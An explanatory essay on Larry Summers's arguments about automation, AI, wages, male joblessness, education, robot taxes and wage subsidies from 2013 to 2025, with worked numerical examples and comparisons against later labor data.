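# Larry Summers on AI, jobs and inequality

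## How machines could lower wages: Summers's argument of 2013 and 2014

Larry Summers, born in 1954, is an American economist who has worked in universities and government. He was chief economist of the World Bank from 1991 to 1993, US Treasury Secretary under Bill Clinton from 1999 to 2001 and president of Harvard University from 2001 to 2006. Under Barack Obama he directed the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. He joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in November 2023. Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that he resigned on November 19, 2025. He gave up that seat and other public roles after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

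Summers was speaking about automation a decade before he joined OpenAI. He argued that machines and software can do a worker's job outright, which economists call labor substitution, as well as help the worker do it. The difference matters for pay because a better tool makes an hour of work worth more, while a machine that can do the whole job competes with the worker for it. He made the argument in the summer of 2013 in the Feldstein Lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an organization of academic economists, and a year later for a general audience in the Wall Street Journal. He later extended it to schools, taxes and the prospects of doctors and programmers.

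### The Luddites and a new equation

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. When Summers was a student at MIT in the early 1970s, "Luddite" meant anyone who feared that automation would eliminate all the jobs, and economists thought little of such people. The respectable view, which he associated with the MIT economist Robert Solow, was that the jobs could not all disappear, because more production brings more income and so more demand. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, the printed version of the lecture, Summers (2014) recalled that he had thought the matter simple until a few years earlier, but said, "I'm not so completely certain now."

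His doubts came from the data. The share of men aged 25 to 54 without a job had been rising for decades, even after he adjusted for the business cycle. More Americans were drawing disability insurance than were doing production work in factories. The top 1%'s share of total income was about ten percentage points higher than a generation before, a shift he estimated at $10,000 for each household in the other 99%. Profits' share of income had also risen.

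These facts are hard to square with the textbook account of production, Y = F(K, L). Here Y is output, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L the amount of labor and F the rule that turns the two inputs into output. With only two inputs, more of one makes the other more valuable, so more machinery must mean higher wages. Summers proposed a different equation:

Y = F(βK, L + λ(1−β)K)

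The symbol β is the fraction of capital used in the customary way, as equipment for workers. The rest, (1−β)K, does what workers do. One unit of it can replace λ units of labor, so the machines' contribution, λ(1−β)K, is added to L. Summers called this a metaphor and hesitated to call it a model.

Summers said that owners will divide capital between the two uses until it earns the same in both. He concluded that output rises, wages fall and capital's share of income goes up. Deriving these results requires assumptions that he did not spell out: doubling both inputs doubles output, each extra unit of one input alone adds less than the one before, and competition makes each input earn what its last unit adds (its marginal product).

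A worker earns the wage w, and a machine in its customary use earns r. A machine that replaces workers does the work of λ people, so it earns λw. If λw is larger than r, owners switch machines to replacing workers until the two returns are equal. Output rises because each machine that switches produces more in its new use. The wage falls because each switch takes away equipment and adds to the supply of labor, leaving less equipment for each unit of labor, human or mechanical. The labor share, meaning the part of national income that workers receive, is wL/Y, where L is the amount of human labor and Y is output. Since w falls, L is unchanged and Y rises, the labor share must fall and the share going to capital's owners must rise.

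Summers gave no numbers, so the following example is not from his lecture. Let F be the square root of the product of its two inputs, with K = 400, L = 100 and λ = 1, so that one machine can replace one worker. Before substitution is possible, output is √(400 × 100) = 200. With this F, the marginal product of an input is half of output divided by the amount of that input, so each worker earns 1 and each machine earns 0.25. Workers as a group receive 100 of the 200.

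Now machines become able to do the workers' jobs. An owner who switches a machine to this work can at first earn 1 from it instead of 0.25. Owners keep switching machines until the two inputs are equal, with 250 machines serving as equipment and 150 working alongside the 100 people. Output is then √(250 × 250) = 250 and the wage is 0.5.

| | No substitution, K = 400 | Substitution, K = 400 | Substitution, K = 800 |
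|---|---|---|---|
| Machines used as equipment | 400 | 250 | 450 |
| Machines replacing workers | 0 | 150 | 350 |
| Output | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Wage | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labor share | 50% | 20% | 11% |

Doubling the capital stock leaves the wage unchanged. Owners again divide the machines so that the two inputs are equal. Output rises from 250 to 450, and the owners receive the whole gain. Under the old equation the same doubling would have raised the wage from 1 to about 1.41.

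In *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech* (2014), a long post about the lecture on his blog The Grumpy Economist, the economist John Cochrane wrote that he had spent a few hours on the equation and could not verify the properties Summers ascribed to it. Under the assumptions above, those properties do hold, provided machines are good enough and plentiful enough to be worth switching from equipment to substitute workers. In the example, nothing happens while λ is below 0.25, because a machine would earn less as a substitute worker than as equipment. Cochrane also took the equation to mean that more capital lowers wages. The last column of the table shows that this is not quite right, since more capital leaves the wage unchanged once substitution is under way. The wage falls when λ rises, that is, when machines get better at the work. At λ = 4 it would be 0.25. Summers warned that, given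 such possibilities, some kinds of labor might no longer earn a subsistence income.

In the equation, all workers are alike, so a machine that can replace one can replace any. The equation also leaves out new tasks for people. Earlier machinery created occupations that nobody had foreseen, and wages could recover if people kept an advantage in the new work. Who owns the machines is left out too. Output per person in the example rises from 2 to 2.5, so a population that owned its capital in equal shares would be better off despite the lower wage.

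The equation also includes only one good, so it cannot represent changes in the price of one good relative to another. Summers discussed prices in the second half of the lecture.

### Why successful industries shrink

Summers borrowed his first example from the economist William Nordhaus. Productivity in making light has grown roughly as fast as in making computer chips, but people want darkness at night and have little use for brighter rooms. Candle making was an important trade in the 1800s, but hardly anyone works in producing light today.

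The outcome in such cases depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose that output per worker doubles and the price halves. If purchases also double, the industry needs as many workers as before. If purchases rise by only half, it needs a quarter fewer. Farming lost workers this way. In his Wall Street Journal essay *The Economic Challenge of the Future*, Summers (2014) wrote that over a third of American workers had been in agriculture a century earlier, compared with 1% to 2% at the time of writing, even though food was more abundant than ever. He expected manufacturing to follow, and noted that even in China, despite its success as an exporter, factories employed a smaller share of the workforce than in 1990.

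The same process appears in prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures prices and employment, sets its consumer price indices at 100 for 1982 to 1984. In the lecture, Summers showed that in September 2012 the overall index was 231, while the index for televisions was 5, toys 53, clothing 127, medical care 419, and college tuition and fees 706. Someone whose pay had only kept up with the overall index could therefore buy about 46 times as much television as in the early 1980s, but only a third as much college. On this reading, the familiar finding that American real wages have stagnated is an average, which hides that workers could buy far more factory goods but less medical care and education.

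Cochrane doubted the television figure. A set cost about $500 both in 1980 and when he was writing. The index falls so far because statisticians count one modern set as many old ones, and they may take that ratio from the high prices that the first buyers of a new model will pay. Summers joked about the Bureau's "rather energetic" adjustment for quality. His argument does not depend on televisions, since the index for durable goods as a whole stood at 112, less than half the overall index.

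This argument gave Summers a way to reconcile two pessimistic views. The first, which he linked to the investor Peter Thiel and the economist Robert Gordon, is that productivity growth has stalled. The second is that machines will leave ordinary people with few jobs. These views seem to conflict, because productivity should be soaring if machines can do everyone's work. Summers suggested that productivity does soar in some industries, but that those industries then shrink as a share of the economy, while work in which productivity barely rises makes up a growing share.

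That remainder is largely health care and education, where he expected government to grow. Economists call the uneven growth of productivity and its consequences Baumol's Law. Summers added "Moynihan's Corollary", which holds that the slow-growing industries tend to end up in the public sector. If government pays for much of a country's medicine and schooling, and these become more expensive relative to everything else, then providing the same services takes a larger share of national income. He doubted that the old American norm of public revenue or spending around 20% of GDP could be a guide to the future. Official projections were consistent with this, placing health care and social assistance far ahead of every other industry in job growth.

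Summers saw a drawback in this, because Martin Feldstein, the economist for whom the lecture is named, had taught him that the distortion from a tax rises with the square of its rate. A 30% tax therefore causes 2.25 times as much distortion as a 20% tax. Summers left it to public debate whether the state should expand or provide less of the country's health care and education.

Cochrane argued that the causation ran the other way, and that services such as health care are expensive because government runs or regulates them. Airlines, package delivery and telecommunications, he argued, became far more productive once government withdrew. The price indices cannot settle this dispute, since toys would be cheap and tuition costly under either account.

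Recent hiring fits the forecast for health care better than the one for government. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that health care added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, while government lost 12,000. Summers had thought the official projections too high for retail, which lost 6,000 jobs, and for transportation and warehousing, which lost 13,000. But manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. These are small one-month changes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists all major industries as showing little or no change. Payrolls are also a poor measure of what Summers had in mind, because government can pay for care that private hospitals deliver.

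### The jobs he listed in 2014

Workers who left farms found jobs in factories and services. In the Wall Street Journal essay, Summers doubted that workers displaced by software would have comparable alternatives, because software was reaching services too. He wrote that within a generation taxis would have no drivers and shops would have no cashiers. Voice recognition would run call centers, and bots would write routine news stories. Expert systems would deliver counseling, software would do financial analysis, and a single teacher would reach hundreds of thousands of students, with software tailoring the homework to each of them.

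Even then, Summers extended substitution beyond manual and clerical jobs to financial analysis and counseling, which are cognitive work, consisting mainly of handling information and making judgments. In the earlier lecture, he had answered the labor economist Lawrence Katz's remark that computers do not do empathy by saying that for years there had been programs that consoled people by prompting them to say more about their troubles. He also mentioned software that agreed with human graders of student papers more reliably than the graders agreed with one another. The consoling programs were thin evidence about counseling, since returning sympathetic stock phrases is only a small part of what a counselor does.

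Summers had several reasons to expect a harder transition than the move out of farming. The change would be faster and affect more of the economy, and more sectors were already losing jobs than creating them. Software is also general-purpose, so it can eliminate the jobs it has created. People used to say that the video recorder might be bad for cinemas but had made Blockbuster, the rental chain, a large employer. Summers concluded that the main economic problem would shift from producing enough to providing enough good jobs. A generation from 2014 runs to about 2040, so there are still years left for most of what he listed to happen.

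### Forecasts for men out of work

Summers's forecasts for employment as a whole are easier to check. He followed prime-age men, those aged 25 to 54, because society expects nearly all of them to work. Their non-employment rate, the share without a job whether or not they are looking for one, was 1 in 20 in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 2013 lecture, he extended the trend and forecast a rate between 1 in 7 and 1 in 6 (14.3% to 16.7%) a decade later.

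The rate at the time was at the upper end of that range or above it, because the recession had raised it. Brookings (2014), a Washington research institute, put the rate at 6% in the early 1970s, 13% in late 2007, nearly 20% in 2009 and 17% in early 2014. Summers was in effect predicting that the recovery would not bring the rate back to its pre-crisis level.

Summers then became more pessimistic. In the 2014 essay he expected 1 in 6 prime-age men to be out of work even under normal business conditions, and a quarter a generation later if trends continued. More than half of all men would then be out of work for more than a year at some point in their prime years. In *Men Without Work* (Summers 2016), written after he reviewed Nicholas Eberstadt's book on the subject, he called a quarter by mid-century a likely underestimate and expected more than a third.

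Summers argued that a straight-line projection left out four things. Technology would destroy jobs faster than before, including those of drivers and cashiers. The workforce was unlikely to repeat the gains in education and health of the previous fifty years. Not working might be contagious, in which case it would spread exponentially. Marriage was also in decline, and unmarried men are out of work much more often than married men. In an interview the next year, Axios' *Summers*, he said technology had already been reducing the demand for labor for 40 years.

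The ten-year forecast came close. In 2023, 13.7% of prime-age men did not have jobs, according to *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. That is just below the bottom of Summers's range for that year. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for the group, for March 2026, is 13.8%, or about 1 in 7. It probably still holds, because the employment rate for prime-age men and women together was 80.7% in both March and November, the month covered by Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. About 1.8 million fewer men are out of work than Summers expected in his 2014 essay, which put the share at 1 in 6.

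The longer forecasts look much worse. Between the early 1970s and late 2007 the rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year. From then until March 2026 it rose by less than 0.05 points a year, apart from a jump during the pandemic, when it averaged 18.2% in 2020. It would have to rise by nearly 0.5 points a year from now on to reach a quarter by 2050, and by about 0.8 points a year to reach a third. It could still rise about that fast if AI takes over the work that Summers listed, but so far there is no sign in the data of the acceleration he predicted.

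It is also uncertain how much of the earlier rise technology caused. In *Men without work*, his review of Eberstadt for the Financial Times, Summers (2016) noted that a larger share of prime-age men were in the labor force in France and even Greece than in the United States, though both countries have rigid labor markets and large welfare systems. Europeans have access to much the same machines, so something particular to the United States must also be a cause. A smaller gap remains. In the third quarter of 2025, 87.7% of prime-age men had jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, compared with 86.2% in the matching FRED series for the United States.

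Cochrane had argued in 2014 that Summers's equation yields low wages, but that low wages alone do not explain why men stop working. Men in Bangladesh work hard for very low pay, as American men did in 1910. Cochrane pointed to disability insurance and the many other benefits and taxes that make work pay less. Summers had conceded in the lecture that disability insurance discourages work, though he thought technological and social change had caused much of its growth. He had also remarked that people on high wages now work longer hours than people on low wages, so a falling wage might itself lead men to stop working.

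Most of these men are not looking for a job. The unemployment rate for the group, which counts only those who are looking, was 3.5% in March 2026 according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate*, which implies that more than three quarters of the men without work were not looking. Remy Levin, a University of Connecticut economist who has studied why men leave the labor force, listed several causes in an interview for Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026). Disability payments and the safety net make it possible to live without a job, and norms about not working or staying with one's parents may have loosened. Levin also stressed what men believe they will get from working. He said that young men who read online that there will be no jobs see little point in pursuing one. That would raise the non-employment rate even where machines had not replaced anyone.

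## Education, worker power and the robot tax, 2015 to 2020

On February 19, 2015, Summers joined a Hamilton Project panel in Washington on technology and work. The project is an economic policy group within Brookings, and its director, the economist Melissa Kearney, had just co-written a paper urging the country to raise workers' skills. Summers doubted that remedy, but also raised a difficulty for his own view that machines were displacing workers.

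Whether machines help workers or replace them, output per hour should rise quickly. But in *The Future of Work* (2015), a partial transcript of the panel, Summers called the productivity figures for the previous dozen years "dismal". If technology takes a long time to have its effects, he said, it cannot have caused much of the inequality and job loss already seen.

He illustrated the point with shop cashiers, in remarks that Mike Konczal, an economist at the liberal Roosevelt Institute, transcribed in *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015). A retailer would keep its cashiers until the new checkout system worked. While technicians were installing it, the shop would need both groups, so employment should rise for a time. Job losses should therefore come when the productivity gains arrive, not years earlier.

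The puzzle also applies to Summers's 2013 equation, in which output per worker rises once machines start replacing people. His account of shrinking industries only partly answers it, because an industry shedding workers on a national scale is still large enough to affect average productivity. Summers told the panel that he had not heard a satisfactory explanation.

### Training as an "evasion"

Summers objected to relying on training because he thought there were too few jobs. He called the idea that training would solve the problem "fundamentally an evasion". Without more demand for labor, he argued, training helps one person get a job that someone else would have had. He also argued that if employers were short of skilled people, they would be bidding up pay. Wage growth had been stuck at 2% for five years, and he did not think that even 3% of the economy had the rapid wage increases that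 a shortage would produce.

Konczal wrote that Summers and the MIT economist David Autor had discredited the robot story. Two weeks later Summers clarified his position in an interview with Jim Tankersley, published in The Washington Post as *Robots are hurting middle class workers and education won’t solve the problem* (2015). He still saw a wave of labor substitution, probably in its early stages. When he started out, he said, a university economics department had one assistant for every two professors. By 2015 voice mail, word processing and email had reduced that to a couple of assistants for a couple of dozen professors. He considered technology an important cause of inequality but perhaps not the dominant one. He also named globalization, weak demand for labor and economic rents, meaning income above what is needed to get people to work or invest.

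In the Roosevelt Institute's *What are the Robots Doing?* (2015), Konczal answered that he and Summers did not disagree. Summers, he argued, had rejected the claim that technology, or a lack of technical skills, explained the weak recovery from the 2008 recession, but not the claim that technology contributed to 35 years of stagnant wages and rising inequality. That is a fair reading of the interview, but the productivity puzzle is harder to confine to the recovery, because the dozen years of poor productivity that Summers cited began well before the recession.

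In the interview Summers praised education as an investment and cited evidence that a better kindergarten teacher can raise a child's lifetime wages by a few percent. He gave four reasons why it would not do much about inequality:

- Almost two-thirds of the 2030 labor force had already left school.
- Most inequality is among people with the same level of education.
- Earnings are more unequal among college graduates than among high school graduates, so sending more people to college adds some inequality.
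- More schooling would have little effect on the rising share of the top 1%, which he thought was probably the most important part of the problem.

### What more college degrees would change

Kearney disagreed with Summers's remarks at the panel, but the two soon worked out how much they disagreed. *Increasing Education* (Hershbein, Kearney and Summers, 2015) simulated what would happen if one in ten American men aged 25 to 64 without a bachelor's degree gained one. The share of men with degrees would rise from 32% to 39%, almost as large an increase as in the previous 34 years. The simulation gave each new graduate an income drawn at random from those of existing graduates. Since graduates would then be less scarce, it also lowered graduates' earnings by about 9% and raised other men's by about 9%.

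| Men's annual earnings, in 2013 dollars | 1979 | 2013 | 2013 with more graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $14,324 | $6,100 | $8,720 |
| Median | $37,838 | $34,000 | $37,060 |
| 90th percentile | $75,676 | $100,000 | $101,920 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

A man at the 25th percentile would earn 43% more, which supports Kearney's case for raising skills. But the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, would move only a seventh of the way back to its 1979 level, as Summers had argued.

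Marshall Steinbaum and John Schmitt of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth objected that relative wages would not adjust in this way while jobs were scarce. The adjustment makes little difference to the result. The ratio of median earnings to earnings at the 25th percentile falls from 5.57 to 4.25 with it and to 4.37 without it.

Summers's own remark about a limited number of jobs is a bigger problem for the simulation, in which new graduates earn what other graduates earn without displacing anyone. The three economists replied to their critics in the Hamilton Project's *What increasing education will and will not do for earnings* (2015), saying that they were looking at the long run, not at the worst labor market in several generations. On that view, Summers's complaint that training only reshuffles jobs holds in a weak economy but need not hold in a strong one.

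### A trillion dollars a year

At the panel, someone suggested expanding the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supplements the yearly earnings of low-income workers, instead of raising the minimum wage. Summers favored a larger credit but thought it far too small for the problem. If incomes were distributed as they had been in 1979, he said, the top 1% would have $1 trillion less a year and the bottom 80% $1 trillion more, or about $11,000 per family. He guessed that the EITC cost $50 billion. The most ambitious plans would enlarge it by a third or a half, and even the larger increase would add only $25 billion, or 2.5% of the $1 trillion.

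Summers wanted several measures because none came close to being enough on its own. He put the most emphasis on demand. Power shifts from employers to workers when workers, rather than jobs, are scarce, so he called for public investment and a "high-pressure economy". He also wanted more progressive taxes, including an estate tax with its many loopholes closed.

His other target was rents. Profits were at record highs in 2015 while real interest rates were at record lows. He reasoned that if profits reflected a high return on new investment, interest rates should have been high too, so a good part of profits must be rent. Government could reduce rents by loosening restrictive zoning, trimming overgenerous patents and other intellectual property rights, and ending implicit subsidies to finance. This would lower prices and raise real wages. Workers could claim more of the remaining rents through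 unions, minimum wages and profit sharing. Summers had held much of this view before the panel. Brad DeLong noted in Equitable Growth's *The Intellectual War Over the Rise of the Machines Continues…* that a commission Summers co-chaired had called for full employment, stronger collective bargaining and public investment.

These remedies could encourage employers to replace workers with machines, because unions and minimum wages make workers more expensive by comparison. Summers judged that changing the minimum wage, near its level at the time, would have very little effect on employment. His judgment applied to existing technology and would be less reliable if machines became able to do more of the same jobs.

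### Worker power as a rival explanation

In 2020 Summers and Anna Stansbury, then a doctoral student at Harvard, made workers' declining bargaining power their main explanation for four American trends since the early 1980s: a falling labor share, rising stock market values, low unemployment and low inflation. *Declining worker power and American economic performance* (Stansbury and Summers 2020) argues that if workers lose the ability to claim part of their employers' profits, shareholders keep more, firms have more reason to hire, and wages put less pressure on prices. Many economists blamed growing monopoly power for the first two trends, but that should lead to more inflation and unemployment, because a monopolist raises prices and restricts output.

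A third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, compared with 6% by 2020. The extra pay for working at a large or highly profitable company had also shrunk, in part because companies replaced staff, such as security guards, with cheaper contractors. The labor share and unemployment fell most in the industries where workers lost the most power. Stansbury and Summers estimated that this loss of power was large enough to account for the entire fall in the labor share over four decades.

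If so, technology explains little, whereas in the 2013 equation machines alone lower the labor share. Answering questions about the paper, Stansbury and Summers accepted that technology had given firms alternatives to their workers and might have helped managers monitor them. But they attributed a large part of the decline in worker power to other causes. Unionization followed different paths in countries with similar technology and trade. In the United States, it fell about as much in industries sheltered from foreign trade as in exposed ones. Lawmakers had also weakened labor protections, and shareholders had become more demanding.

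This evidence is stronger against trade than against technology. Industries sheltered from trade can automate just as exposed ones can, so comparing them does not show that automation was unimportant. The paper also does not explain the growing number of prime-age men without work, which had worried Summers most. If firms became keener to hire, that growth needs another explanation, possibly his 2013 suggestion that low pay itself leads men to stop working.

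Summers was still concerned about technology when Gardels (2017) asked him, in *Globalization Will Work If We Stop Catering To The Elite*, whether technology or globalization was the greater threat to jobs and equality. He chose technology, because manufacturing employment had shrunk relative to the economy even in Germany and China, the big exporters. His answer is consistent with the 2020 paper because he was comparing technology with globalization, not with the loss of worker power.

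### The dispute over taxing robots

In February 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a robot tax on machines that replace workers. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax on it, so a robot that takes over the work should be taxed similarly (quoted in Brancaccio, 2017, *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense*).

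Summers shared Gates's concern. Later that March, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away and "not even on my radar screen". Summers (2017) likened Mnuchin's view to creationism in biology and predicted that autonomous vehicles would affect millions of jobs within 15 years. But he thought Gates had chosen the wrong remedy.

Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, asked why anyone would single out robots, since boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labor, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine. He doubted that experts could separate labor-saving from labor-enhancing technology, or that tax authorities could administer the distinction. He added that many such machines improve the product. Self-driving cars will probably be safer, and robots already help surgeons. Because competitors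 copy new ideas, innovators capture only a small part of the benefit, which is as good a reason to subsidize them as to tax them.

Summers's most fundamental argument against a robot tax was that it would be wasteful. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would stop anyone from building them, and society would lose the extra output. He preferred to build the robots and compensate the displaced workers through taxes and transfers. He added that in an open world, a tax on technology is likely to drive production abroad instead of creating jobs at home.

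The earlier example with 400 machines and 100 workers illustrates his point. Substitution cuts workers' income from 100 to 50 and raises the owners' from 100 to 200, so the owners could repay the workers' loss of 50 and still be 50 better off than before. A robot tax that prevented all substitution would leave each group with 100. Compensation is better here, as long as the government makes the transfer and owners do not respond to the tax that funds it by investing less.

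A robot tax need not be so high, however. Suppose the government takes 20% of what machines earn when they replace workers. Owners then move some of these machines back to use as equipment, which cuts the number of substitute workers from 150 to 122. The wage rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so workers gain about 6 in total wages, even before the government spends any of the revenue. Output falls by only 1.5, from 250 to 248.5, because the machines that switch back produce almost as much as equipment as they did in the workers' jobs.

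Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, made a more elaborate case for a modest tax. Their model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it supports low earners generously, a highly paid worker can cut back to a few hours, earn the same low income and collect the support. This limits how much the government can redistribute. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so fewer highly paid workers are tempted to do this and the government can do more for routine workers.

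The best robot tax in their model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then drops to zero, because by then the workers who were too old to change occupation have retired, and generous support for later routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills. Writing for VoxEU, the three economists agreed with Summers that automation could always leave everyone better off if the government could set a separate fixed tax or payment for each kind of worker, but they did not think it could. They also did not adopt Gates's reasoning, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

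In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo raised a different objection, that the existing tax system already favored automation. They estimated that the effective US tax rate on labor was 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment was 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. This gap may lead a firm to install a machine for the tax saving even if the machine is hardly more productive than the worker. Such automation displaces people without adding much to output, which may also partly explain Summers's productivity puzzle.

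Their preferred solution was to tax labor at about 18% and capital at about 27%, which would make a special tax on automation unnecessary. If Congress kept the existing labor and capital tax rates, an automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.1%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%.

These figures depend on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, noted that Acemoglu and colleagues had assumed an elasticity of 0.67, while another study had estimated 6 to 14. A higher elasticity means that a tax on capital discourages more saving and investment, which weakens the case for raising it. Acemoglu and colleagues countered that such estimates measure firms' demand for equipment, not the long-run supply of capital.

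Both groups answered Summers's argument about waste, but not his practical objections. Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that the government can tell which purchases are robots, and Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that it can tell which tasks can be automated. Neither model includes foreign countries that production could move to.

Summers's position also has a practical weakness, because the winners may never compensate the losers. He compared a robot tax to protectionism, since economists regard opening to trade as equivalent to acquiring a new technology. But the United States opened to trade without fully compensating the workers who lost from it, and his trillion-dollar comparison showed how little redistribution had offset the shift in incomes. Advocates of a robot tax face a similar obstacle, because Congress would have to pass the tax as well.

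### Paying people to work

In the column on Gates, Summers listed infrastructure spending, reform of education and retraining, targeted wage subsidies and possibly direct public employment as better approaches. He again included training, but now alongside measures that would create jobs. In the interview with Gardels, he explained the wage subsidy, a government payment that tops up the hourly wage of low-paid workers. A person earning $8 an hour would get another $4, and a person earning $10 would get another $3.

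He contrasted this with the EITC, using simplified figures. A worker who earns $20,000 a year receives a $10,000 credit, and one who earns $30,000 receives $5,000. A worker who raises their earnings from $20,000 to $30,000 by working longer hours therefore keeps only half of the extra pay. Under the wage subsidy, a worker paid $8 an hour receives the full $12 for each additional hour.

Summers said that the subsidy would not distort effort. This is true of hours worked, but the subsidy weakens the reward for learning a skill or finding a better-paid job. A raise from $8 to $10 an hour lifts the worker's total from $12 to only $13, because the subsidy falls by $1. Employers and workers can also gain by underreporting wages. If they report a wage of $8 instead of $10, the employer saves $2 and the worker loses $1, and they can share the difference. Summers conceded that the scheme would be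 harder to enforce than a tax credit.

Unlike a higher minimum wage, a wage subsidy raises pay without giving employers more reason to automate. A worker can take home $12 while costing the employer $8, so a machine still has to do the job for less than $8. But the public cost grows if better machines keep pushing market wages down, and people without a job get nothing. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, would reach them. Summers preferred the subsidy because a basic income requires no effort and he believed people want to work. He saw plenty for them to do in child care, care of the elderly and preventive medicine, though much of this work has no obvious business model and would need public support.

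A year later he and two Harvard colleagues proposed aiming such support at particular places. *Jobs for the Heartland* (Austin, Glaeser and Summers, 2018) reported that in 2016 more than 35% of prime-age men in Flint, Michigan, were out of work, compared with 5% in Alexandria, Virginia. Americans used to leave poor areas for rich ones, but fewer were moving, partly because housing in rich areas had become expensive. The abstract of *Saving the heartland* (Austin, Glaeser and Summers, 2018) ranked fighting long-term joblessness above fighting income inequality.

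They argued for targeting on the grounds that the same increase in demand for labor puts more people to work where many are jobless. They compared how local economies responded to changes in national industries, Chinese imports and military spending. In all three cases, joblessness responded more in places where it had been high, although the difference was not statistically significant for military spending. They called the results "far from definitive".

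One option was to pay larger employment subsidies in states with high joblessness. Another was to change benefits that discourage work. Housing vouchers and food stamps in effect took 30 cents of each extra dollar that a low-income worker earned, and the government could reduce this to 20 cents where employment was most responsive. Austin and colleagues warned that larger subsidies in depressed areas could discourage people from moving to places with better prospects and push up local housing prices. To avoid this, they suggested shifting money within a depressed area from benefits for people out of work to support for people in work, without sending the area more money overall. Residents who still could not find a job would bear the cost.

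## Which workers he expected AI to replace, 2023 to 2026

The wage subsidies and regional aid that Summers proposed in 2017 and 2018 were for people on low pay or out of work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he began to warn about highly paid people. "More and more, I think ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class," he wrote on X in April 2023. He expected it to take over doctors' work of hearing symptoms and making diagnoses before it changed nurses' work, such as helping patients get up. In November 2023, when Summers joined OpenAI's board, Confino (2023) quoted the post in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*.

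### Doctors before nurses

Summers said earlier machines had mostly replaced people doing routine jobs, such as cotton pickers, typists and telephone operators. He told Bloomberg that AI might well threaten work that relies on IQ much more than work that relies on EQ, or emotional intelligence. He thought this also explained some of the alarm, because the people who write articles, and their friends, were more at risk than in the past.

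Summers had already included cognitive work in his 2014 list of threatened jobs, but the order in which he expected AI to replace different kinds of work was new. In 2013 he had made light of the idea that computers cannot do empathy, and in 2014 he had expected software to provide counseling. From 2023 he treated empathy as one of the last things a machine would replace.

The comparison with nurses combines a physical obstacle with an emotional one. Helping a patient out of bed takes a capable robot. In a talk in Hong Kong in March 2024, Summers spoke instead of a nurse holding a frightened patient's hand (Daniel, 2024, *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member*). Part of that is comfort, which software can offer without a body if patients will accept it. In an interview in September 2025, Summers listed AI companions, along with Netflix and food delivery, among the things that give people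 less reason to go out and meet. If he is right, machines already provide some of the company he had thought hard to replace.

### His ties to the industry

Summers wrote the post seven months before he took the board seat, so the seat cannot explain it. But he had been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in OpenAI, since 2011, so he already had a tie to technology investors when he first made the argument about substitution in the 2013 lecture. According to Confino, he was also a director of the payments company Block, the property technology firm Doma and the software company Skillsoft.

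These ties gave him a possible reason to play up what software can do, but they do not show how much he stood to gain or that money shaped his views. Some of his forecasts did little to help investors, including one he made in Hong Kong that AI would bring no "productivity miracle" within three to five years.

His OpenAI board seat may have influenced him more through the people he met. In October 2024 he told Walker (2024), in *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*, that OpenAI took up about a day a week and that he was learning about the technology partly by talking to its staff. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *The Economics of AI* (2024), he said he joined because he thought he could contribute and would find the work intellectually fulfilling.

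### How soon

Summers gave the forecasts below in a 2023 interview with GZERO Media, in the Hong Kong talk, to Walker, on the NEJM podcast and in the September 2025 interview.

| Date | Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Less impact than many people fear in most sectors | 3 years |
| 2023 | More impact | 10 to 15 years |
| March 2024 | No productivity miracle | 3 to 5 years |
| March 2024 | A prospect of replacing "almost all forms of human labor" | A generation |
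| October 2024 | AI does 25% to 75% of what AI researchers spend their time on | 5 years |
| December 2024 | AI takes on the tasks of many people who write AI software | 1 to 2 years |
| September 2025 | AI replaces a substantial part of the leading labs' programmers and researchers | Months, not years |

Summers's rule of thumb was that new technology takes longer to arrive than people expect and then spreads faster than they thought possible. The slow start is part of what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which companies work on a technology for years before it adds anything to measured output. His example was the self-driving car. Tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had worked on it, but no taxi or truck driver had lost a job to it. In 2015 he had made a similar point about technicians installing checkout machines while the cashiers were still at work.

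The short horizons at the bottom of the table apply only to AI companies. Summers gave a range of 25% to 75% because he was uncertain, and he declined when Walker offered to settle on 50%. The range also covered chores such as scheduling and ordering lunch. The 2025 forecast was bolder because it was about staff and not just tasks, but Summers presented it as the judgment of the leading AI companies.

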